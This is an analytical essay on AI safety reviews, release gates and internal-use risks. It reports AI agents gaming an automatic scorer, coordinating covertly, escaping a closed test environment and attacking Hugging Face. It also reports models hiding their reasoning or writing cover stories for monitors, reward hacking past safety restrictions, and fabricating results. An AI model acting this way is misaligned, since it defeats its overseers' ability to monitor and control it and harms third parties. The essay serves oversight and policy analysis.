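The earliest of these cases began in late 2022, when Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint safety board to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had run the test without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test before it reached users. Of the cases in which a company bypassed a review, this is the best supported because Microsoft confirmed it, although it involved a small trial rather than a full launch.

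OpenAI reviewed GPT-4o in a hurry before launching it on 13 May 2024. The Washington Post reported in July that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk into about a week and had sent out invitations to a launch party before staff knew the results. One unnamed employee said the company had basically failed at the process. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

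The tests done in a week were those under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was then a few months old. Outside red-teamers had worked on versions of the model for much longer. OpenAI rated the model "medium", which its rules allowed it to release, so the short testing period did not visibly break a rule. It is less clear what would have happened if the result had been "high". A company that has already sent invitations to a launch party can still call off the launch, but its reviewers know which result everyone is hoping for. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch.

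A similar complaint followed in April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its o3 model. The Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that staff and outside testers now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into the work. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

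Automation helps with tests that a computer can run and grade. A thousand coding tasks that once took weeks may now take a night. It helps less with discoveries that depend on a person getting to know a model and trying something nobody had thought of. METR, which tested o3 before its release, said it had done its testing in a relatively short time and with simple tools.

OpenAI also changed its rules just before releasing o3. It published its revised Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and released o3, the first model it had assessed under the new version, the next day. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that o3 did not reach the High threshold in any category. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI revised the framework to let o3 through, but outsiders had only one day to study the new rules before the release.

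Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drew complaints about the reporting rather than the testing. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a shorter equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. In August, TIME reported that sixty British lawmakers had accused the company of breaking its Seoul summit commitments. Google said it had kept them and that outside testers had checked the model.

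Google may have finished every test before 25 March, so the late model card doesn't prove that the review was late. But the public was using the model before anyone outside Google could compare its results with the company's framework, and calling a release experimental doesn't make it safer for the people using it.

### What staff say about models not yet released

Mills reported in Axios on 24 November 2026 that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Her sources, who were familiar with debates inside the companies, said the models had become difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

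They gave two technical reasons. First, during reinforcement learning, more capable models are better at earning reward by cheating, which can include bypassing a safety restriction. Second, monitoring is becoming less reliable. Researchers have long checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy whoever is checking. The second claim is consistent with what OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI's strongest examples came from tests in which the company had told the model to evade detection.

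Some staff think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people who knew the models feared executives would choose profit over safety.

In their replies, the companies did not dispute that staff had these doubts. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. Sam Altman had also promoted a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development.

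More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and people who work with the models have evidence that outsiders lack. But the report says "many" without giving a number. Some of its sources were outside the two companies, and people who talk to a reporter about a danger are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. The report is good evidence of a serious disagreement, though it only weakly indicates how many staff are on each side.

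It also describes opinions about future releases, and does not identify a review that executives overruled. Its value as evidence about release gates will depend on what the companies do next. Staff have discussed one option in which the companies would keep their best models to themselves and sell narrower products for business, science and mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* notes that researchers also see risks in internal use. If a company instead releases one of these models widely, it should explain in the system card what changed between the staff's doubts and the launch.

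### What the record supports

The table judges each case against the five conditions. "Unclear" means that the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

| Case | Finished before the decision | Could have failed the model | Changed the release | Rule stayed fixed | Outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to OpenAI | Unclear | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Anthropic | Unclear | Partly |
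| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to OpenAI | Threshold yes, safeguards no | Partly |
| Muse model | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, according to Meta | Unclear | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | Partly |
| Bing test in India | No | No | No | Unclear | Partly |
| GPT-4o | Yes, but after planning the launch | Unclear | No visible change | Unclear | Partly |
| o3 | Yes, but quickly | Unclear | No visible change | No | Partly |
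| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, according to Google | Unclear | No visible change | Unclear | Partly, and late |

If the reasons given by several companies are true, safety reviews have changed releases. The GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Astra cases are hard to explain as publicity alone, because OpenAI disclosed embarrassing facts about its own products and delayed revenue. Reviews have usually delayed a release by some weeks, limited it to a smaller group of first users or added a layer of protection. Even the one cancelled release was followed by a successor within two months.

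There is much less public evidence about conflicts between reviewers and management. Apart from Apollo's advice on Opus 4, the public can rarely read a reviewer's recommendation, so it usually can't tell whether the company followed, softened or rejected it. If a launch went ahead as planned, the reviewers may have approved it, or they may have objected and been overruled. Kolter's testimony about two requested delays at OpenAI helps a little, but he did not describe a request that management refused.

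Cases that stay private also distort the sample, so the share of known cases in which a review succeeded is a poor guide to the true share. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers across the industry object to 20 releases. Companies change eight of them and overrule the reviewers on the other 12. If companies announce six of the changes to look careful, and only one of the overruled objections leaks to a newspaper, the public knows of seven cases. Reviewers would seem to have succeeded 86% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. The sample could be skewed the other way if employees leak overruled objections more often than companies announce changes.

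All the cases of bypassed, hurried or late reviews come from 2022 to 2025, while the cancellation and the clearest delays come from 2026. This could mean that companies became more careful as their models became more dangerous, or that more recent bypasses are not yet public. The public learned about the Bing test only about a year and a half after it happened, when a former employee described it. With a similar delay, evidence that a company bypassed a review in the autumn of 2026 might not appear until 2028.

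## Risks that arise before the release decision

A gate at public release can't prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is using it internally. OpenAI used GPT-4 inside the company for about six months before launching it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues give both examples in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), though they think these periods have become shorter. Even cancelling a release may leave the risk in place. OpenAI, for example, kept the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training.

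Some models may never reach a release decision. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to keep more of their best systems to themselves, because selling access to a model that can do AI researchers' work would share its advantage with rivals.

The internal version of a model can also be more dangerous than the product. Staff may use copies that don't refuse requests, and they may connect the model to training systems and security controls that no customer can reach.

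### Four risks inside the company

One risk is that the model itself takes harmful actions. It might hide its abilities during tests, copy its own weights to an outside computer or tamper with the training of its successor. In May 2026 METR published a review of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of test environments, and others made up results or tried to hide what they had done. The incidents show that this behaviour happens at several companies, but its rate can't be calculated without the total number of tasks.

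Internal models could also be stolen. Delaney and colleagues think that stealing one is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a released model, and may be harder. But the thief would get a more capable model, possibly before anyone had built defences against it, and the developer could not switch off the stolen copy.

An employee could also misuse a model without stealing it. A customer who wants help with a pathogen has to get past refusals and classifiers, while an employee with access to an unrestricted copy does not. Companies have good reasons to make such copies. Anthropic, for example, used an unrestricted copy of Mythos Preview in a virology trial.

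Finally, a company could use its models to speed up AI research without outsiders knowing. Stix and colleagues worry that the company might unknowingly give this work to a model that covertly pursues its own goals, which could then influence later models. They also worry that a company could gain great economic and political power before governments noticed. Both scenarios are hypothetical. Testing the model's conduct would not detect the second, because it could happen even if the model behaved as intended.

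### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and it intended the agents to work separately in a closed environment. But about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with each other. Around 700 took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

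OpenAI found earlier signs. In May, agents had begun leaving notes for each other during training runs, and by the end of the month some had reached the internet. OpenAI closed that route in early July, but the agents soon found another way to communicate. OpenAI later concluded that it should not rely on closed environments alone to contain highly capable models.

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They found that many agents believed their assigned tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring system. The attack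 on Hugging Face, which the agents had not set out to carry out, grew out of that effort. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports that OpenAI had set an impossible task by mistake. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their test, but with few exceptions they still took part.

The investigators had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught it if it had lied, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). This affects findings that require a person or model to interpret what the agents wrote, such as why hundreds of them joined an attack, more than it affects message counts, which a simple program can produce.

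No release decision could have prevented the attack. According to Sözcü's *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*, OpenAI used the main model involved only for research. Refusing to sell Sol would not have kept it out of an internal test either. The attack also began during the kind of evaluation that a release review depends on. A stricter release gate might have required more of these evaluations and, without better containment, given the agents more opportunities to escape.

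Launch dates may still have contributed. Months before the attack, two employees warned executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages, and its account appears in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously and recognised that it needed to improve its security faster. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents.

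Better monitoring might have stopped the attack. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it ran this test, so the result is weaker evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar attack.

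### The pauses of August and September

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running research tasks in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a new rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security violation is false.

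On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The new monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This incident is better evidence that the monitoring works than the replay, because OpenAI did not choose it. It also shows that a month of work on containment had not prevented a model from reaching the internet.

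OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environment, and they found weaknesses the company had not known about. After repairs, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That statement does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, which matter more as models improve.

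On 22 October two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, also reported several vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. In November METR agreed to assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run from inside the company.

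OpenAI also has a new control system to stop research models faster than before, which can halt further output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports. A person or an automatic rule must still trigger the halt.

The September pause affected OpenAI's work more directly than many release reviews have. But it was triggered by an incident rather than a scheduled review, and OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough.

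### What a safety case contains

OpenAI's proposal of 28 September would require a written safety argument before a frontier training run continues, so that the review comes before the danger. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed using safety cases for decisions to develop a system as well as to deploy it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie each case to a given context. The context matters because an argument that a model is safe without internet access does not establish that it is safe with access.

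Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company, wants its next model to edit the code of one internal project. A short safety case might look like this:

| Part | What Larkfield writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can edit this project's code for three months without an unacceptable risk of sabotage |
| Argument | The model rarely attempts sabotage, monitors catch most attempts, and the rest do little damage |
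| Evidence | No sabotage in 600 tests that offered a chance to do it unseen; monitors caught 98% of planted sabotage; engineers can restore the code from a backup |
| Assumptions | The model behaves in real work as it does in tests; real sabotage is no harder to spot than planted sabotage |
| Grounds for reopening the case | A more capable version, wider access or a serious security incident |

If the tests are independent and representative, 600 tests without sabotage put the 95% upper bound on the sabotage rate at about 0.5% per task. At 20,000 tasks a month, that allows up to 100 attempts, of which the monitors would miss two. Larkfield might accept two undetected attempts a month on a project it can restore. If the model could also edit the code that trains its successor, the damage might spread to the next model, so Larkfield should not accept them, and the same evidence would no longer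 support the claim.

Because the assumptions are written down, a critic can see which ones to check. If the model recognises the tests, its true rate of sabotage could be far above 0.5%. If it hides sabotage better than the engineers hid their planted examples, the monitors could miss 50 of 100 attempts instead of two.

Delaney and colleagues divide such arguments by whether they claim that a model lacks the means, the motive or the opportunity to cause harm. They expect arguments about means to fail first, because models keep improving. Arguments about opportunity depend on controls that testers must keep trying to break. In the long run, they expect evidence about motive to matter most, but it is hard to obtain because models sometimes only pretend to share their developers' aims. In the ExploitGym test, OpenAI had chosen capable models and reduced their safeguards, so the test's safety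 depended largely on the closed environment.

### A review at each stage

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, also describes who would judge a safety case for training under OpenAI's September guidelines. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk in a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. On paper, the head of safety would have more power over a training run than the Safety Advisory Group has over a release, since leadership can reject the group's recommendations.

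The guidelines also include two automatic checks. The training run pauses if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. Developers should track how often a model recognises that someone is testing it, and set levels at which further progress is blocked, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

OpenAI was still implementing these practices when it published them and expected them to change. It also acknowledged that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure that the plan would be enough but thought that fully implementing it would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it stood.

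The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's November account describes two safety reviews that cover the later steps, one before internal deployment and one before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on closed environments and monitoring, because it can't yet be confident of how the model will behave. As a model gains access to more systems, OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own good behaviour and on the limits built into those systems.

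Each model would therefore require three decisions: whether its training may continue, whether staff may use it, and whether customers may use it. The Hugging Face attack happened during research, before either of the two November reviews would have applied. A safety case for training might have prevented the attack if it had also covered the tests run alongside training.

Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before staff began to use it. The review included tests of whether the model was deliberately underperforming. A day is long enough for automated tests but not for human testers, who find problems more slowly.

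### Reports on internal use

Laws in California and New York require developers to address risks from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers touches on them too. The laws leave companies much discretion over what to write. Delaney and colleagues' guide, published in April 2026, proposes a common format. It asks for evidence about harmful actions by the model and about threats from insiders:

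| | Harmful actions by the model | Threats from insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on research and software tasks; ability to hide its reasoning | Help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what public models give |
| Motive | Behaviour when it seems unobserved; cheating and other misconduct | Staff vetting; records of security violations |
| Opportunity | Permissions, monitoring and results of attacks on the controls | Number of people with each level of access; logging |

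The guide also covers how far AI has taken over the company's research. A report might compare the computing power used for experiments designed by people with that used for experiments designed by models. Regulators could then see research speeding up before its results reached a product.

A report should give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion, state what remains uncertain and explain any missing evidence. Public versions can leave out trade secrets and dangerous details. The guide recommends sending the material on insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because a description of the company's defences would help an employee who wanted to defeat them.

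The guide's deadlines make these reports more useful for informing regulators than for stopping anything. A company has 14 days to send an update if a new model or an incident invalidates its previous safety case, and otherwise reports every three months. Agents at OpenAI needed only days to organise and attack another company, so a report on that timetable could have arrived after the harm. Stix and colleagues recommend something closer to a gate, with a dedicated board to oversee decisions on internal deployment and a system card written before deployment begins.

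The guide's standard for acceptable risk also has a weakness. A company has to argue that its internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. The standard would therefore loosen whenever another developer released a more dangerous model, as with OpenAI's exception for careless rivals.

### The cost to safety research

Gates on research can also delay work that makes AI safer. Researchers need access to the newest models to study deception, test monitors and find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI's stricter controls in August caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research, according to Help Net Security, and the September pause stopped evaluations as well as training. The METR investigation also depended on a frontier model, and the investigators could not have finished in six days if every use of such a model had needed a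 long review.

Companies can reduce this burden by matching the scrutiny to what a model can access and how much it does unsupervised. Larkfield could require a few automated checks before a researcher questions a model on an isolated computer, and a full safety case before the model edits training code overnight unsupervised. Delaney and colleagues similarly recommend longer reports for larger increases in risk, and would let companies reuse recent tests that are still valid. Fixing a bug in one of a model's tools would not trigger a new report. The order of work also matters. In August, OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment research into its newly secured environments.

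Proportional scrutiny requires an accurate estimate of a model's access. The agents in the ExploitGym test had very limited permissions, so a rule based only on permissions would have led to a light review. A better rule would also account for what the model could reach if its containment failed, which for a skilled hacking model might include the live internet. A model might also gain ten tools that are each too minor to trigger a review but together give it control over much of a company's research. The guide's quarterly reports are meant to catch this kind of gradual change, though a model could gain all ten tools between reports.

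## Why a company may weaken its own review

When a company delays a release, it pays the full cost of the delay but gets only part of the benefit, because most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. Let H be the harm a model could cause, d the amount by which a delay would reduce the probability of that harm, s the share of the harm that the company itself would bear, and C the cost of the delay to the company. A company that considers only its own finances delays if:

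s × d × H > C

Suppose a delay would cost Larkfield $400 million and give its engineers time to cut the probability of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. The delay would avert $1 billion of expected harm. But if Larkfield would bear only 10% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost sales, the delay would save it $100 million in expected losses, so it would release the model on time. It would delay only if it expected to bear more than 40%. Courts may be unable to make it bear that much, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. If Larkfield were worth $30 billion, it could bear at most 30% of the harm.

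The formula leaves out what users lose while they wait. If they also lost $700 million in benefits, the total cost of the delay would be $1.1 billion, and releasing on time would be the better choice for society too. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that broad access to AI also helps society learn to withstand the disruption it causes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

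The risk of damage to its reputation, by contrast, gives a company a reason to be careful. Larkfield would delay if a disaster would cost it more than $40 billion in total. If lawsuits and lost sales came to $10 billion, the damage to its reputation would have to exceed $30 billion for Larkfield to delay. A large company can lose that much, so it may have more reason to be careful than a small one.

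Nobody knows d precisely either. At a 10% share, Larkfield gains from waiting only if the delay cuts the risk by more than four percentage points. If users lose nothing by waiting, society gains from any cut above 0.4 points. Test results are rarely precise enough to show where a model falls in that range. Executives who would lose money by waiting therefore have a reason to prefer a low estimate, and the data can seldom rule it out. Accepting a reassuring assessment is also easier than overruling an alarming one, so the cost of delay can affect the review as well as the decision that follows.

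### Racing against rivals

A company that delays a release may lose customers to a competitor that releases first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins.

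The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures how much teams mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level, q, and one team considers cutting its level by a small amount, ε:

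1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning rather than losing is worth q × e to it, so the cut gains it εqe/μ.
3. It already had a 1/n chance of winning, and a win is now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/n.

Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss. This happens at a safety level of q = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1. Below complete safety, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ and e are both 1, two teams face a 50% risk of disaster and five teams face an 80% risk. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, but five still face a 60% risk. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

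In another version, every team knows its own capability and its rivals'. The leading team's safety level is then its lead divided by e, capped at 1, so closely matched teams take the greatest risks. With two teams, and μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

For an AI company, cutting safety could mean running shorter tests or interpreting the results more leniently. But the model assumes a single decision and a single winner, with no customers, courts or regulators to punish recklessness. Later researchers have relaxed these assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster that threatens the wider economy, which amounts to a lower e. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, but unsafe developers bear the risk they create.

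*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models the race as a series of rounds in which companies sell products, and customers abandon a company if they find out that it ignored safety. Suppose an unsafe company develops twice as fast as its safe rival and so takes two thirds of the market, instead of the half it would have had by developing safely. If safety costs nothing extra, a chance of exposure above 25% per round makes the unsafe choice less profitable than the safe one, since 75% of two thirds is one half. Reputation can therefore restrain a company if outsiders can find out what it did.

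*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time in response to each other. Safety research advances steadily, and whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race if the danger is low, and keep pace with safety research out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, they may do either. Cooperation is harder if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

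Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals increases the danger, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps firms cooperate. The results differ because firms choose once in the first model and repeatedly in the second. In a single contest, a close rival only gives a firm reason to take more risks. When the contest continues, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding up. AI companies release models repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better, but they also hide much of their progress.

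A company has two separate reasons to hurry, because it gains from being first and bears only part of the harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each contributes during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 6%.

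If being first no longer helped a company win the commercial prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 12%. If the race continued but each company counted all the harm its own research might cause, it would fall only to 33%. In this scenario, liability reduces the risk less than removing the reward for speed does. But Gan took the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed from another group's scenario, and he chose a strength of competition that would produce the racing speed he had assumed. If that probability is 25% instead, competition for the prize explains less than half of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which he removes the causes. His results are therefore more useful for understanding how the two causes interact than for measuring either one.

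People can also take risks because they fear losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Their opponents' behaviour, their own early choices and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, so individual taste for risk did not fully explain them. Executives have advisers and lawyers, which these players lacked, but they also have far more to lose by coming second.

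### Launch dates, shares and careers

The Next Web reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026. If a new model added 10% to that, each week of delay would cost the company about $77 million in sales.

Fundraising adds to the pressure. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for market dominance before stock listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Altman told OpenAI's staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, The Next Web reported, and the company closed its video app, Sora. Earlier, a magazine feature reposted on Readwise described Anthropic rushing to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet while Amodei was closing an investment round that valued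 the company at more than $60 billion.

These reports show that reviewers worked under commercial pressure, but not that they gave in to it. The messages that The New York Times saw are more direct evidence, because in them OpenAI's executives defended the pace of testing by pointing to release dates. California alleges, but has not proved, that OpenAI's culture puts growth first. OpenAI reportedly broke up its Preparedness team in July, and it decided to slow Astra in August, but The Next Web cautions that the order of events does not prove they are connected.

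Incentives suggest that owning shares could make staff reluctant to recommend a delay. Suppose a reviewer at Larkfield owns $3 million of its shares, and delaying a launch would lower their value by 5%. Recommending the delay costs her $150,000. If a disaster would make the shares worthless, and the delay makes one less likely by one percentage point, that reduction is worth $30,000 to her. Like the company, she loses money by recommending a delay that would benefit society. She may well recommend it anyway, since she would also have to live with the disaster.

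A reviewer could also lean towards approval if her promotion depends on managers who want to launch. They will see the lost sales within weeks if she wrongly holds back a safe model, but she will probably never find out if she wrongly clears a dangerous one. Even if 1% of wrongly cleared models caused a disaster, the other 99% would look like correct approvals. No public evidence shows that a named reviewer at an AI company changed a finding to protect their pay or promotion, but such a change would leave little trace.

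### How judgement drifts

Reviewers who are trying to be honest can also become too lenient through motivated reasoning, the tendency to demand more of unwelcome evidence than of welcome evidence. When Larkfield's trial gives a ratio of 2.4, staff might look for errors in the data and ask whether the novices were unusually skilled. If the ratio had been 1.4, they might have accepted it without checking. Each check is reasonable, but staff end up correcting errors that make the model look dangerous and missing errors that make it look safe.

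The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower change in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas leaked through. The design did not allow for any damage to these rings, but engineers had found erosion on one after the shuttle program's second flight, in 1981. They studied it and concluded that the safety margin was still large enough. As more flights returned safely with damaged rings, engineers came to see damage as normal and accepted more of it.

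Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, NASA's staff followed the agency's procedures, recorded their reasons and didn't knowingly gamble with the crew's lives, but each decision started from what they had accepted the time before.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold weather forecast for the morning. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and withdrew the advice. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, although a launch review should require proof that it is safe. The engineers had focused on flights with damaged O-rings, which hid the link between damage and cold. The presidential commission that investigated compared all the flights and found damage on three of the 20 with joint temperatures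 of 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below.

The main criticism of Vaughan is that she mistakes an exercise of power for culture. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued that managers overrode engineers who understood the danger. One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that the joint could cause a loss of life, so the damage had not come to seem normal to everyone. But years of safe flights may have made his warning easier to dismiss. The two explanations call for different remedies, because fixed limits and reviewers from outside the team can counter drift but do little if managers can overrule whoever objects.

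OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face attack partly fits both accounts. After its agents first reached the internet, the company closed the route and continued testing, much as NASA kept flying after studying the damaged rings. But the two employees' warning to executives fits Perrow's account better. Too little is public to say which mattered more. A company can also drift when it judges each new model against the last one, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.5.

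### Incentives that favour caution

A public incident can delay a company longer than a careful review would have. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and its monitoring costs rose. California's attorney general served it with an investigative subpoena in September and sued it in November. The Next Web reported that House Democrats demanded answers from both OpenAI and Anthropic. An incident at one company can therefore harm its competitors, which gives them a reason to want stricter reviews across the industry.

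Liability raises s, the share of the harm that a company bears. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is small beside a delay that costs $400 million, but damages after a disaster could be far larger. California's suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent practices, so a company may face claims even if its model never caused a mass-casualty event. A company will still discount this threat if it expects the case to take years or its role in the harm to be hard to prove.

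Regulators have mixed incentives too. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI-related venture capital, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, helped turn California's multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus. Benefiting this much from the industry might make the state hesitate to restrain it, although California has sued OpenAI.

Business customers have strong reasons to want reliable models. According to The Next Web, OpenAI told shareholders in August that its revenue from businesses had overtaken its revenue from ChatGPT. A company that lets an AI agent edit its records will suffer directly if the agent exceeds its permissions or misreports its work. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults like these, so it had both commercial and safety reasons to hold the model back. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against a biological attack, because most of the victims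 would be strangers.

Companies also compete for researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Joe Benton, who had also left Anthropic's safety team, said the companies were "underinvesting in safety". Departures like these hurt a company that recruits on its reputation for caution, and they remove people who might have objected to the next release.

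### The calls to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were AI's growing ability to build its successors and the Hugging Face attack. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they had, but he didn't propose to stop training. His plan had three steps: evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits on pace among democratic countries, and an attempt at a global agreement. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call the same day.

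Delaying a release could cost a company less if its rivals also delayed. Suppose that $320 million of the $400 million a delay costs Larkfield comes from customers who switch to a faster rival. If every rival waits as well, the delay costs only $80 million. Larkfield would bear 10% of the harm, so waiting saves it $100 million, and it now delays even though its liability hasn't changed. Amodei similarly argues that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

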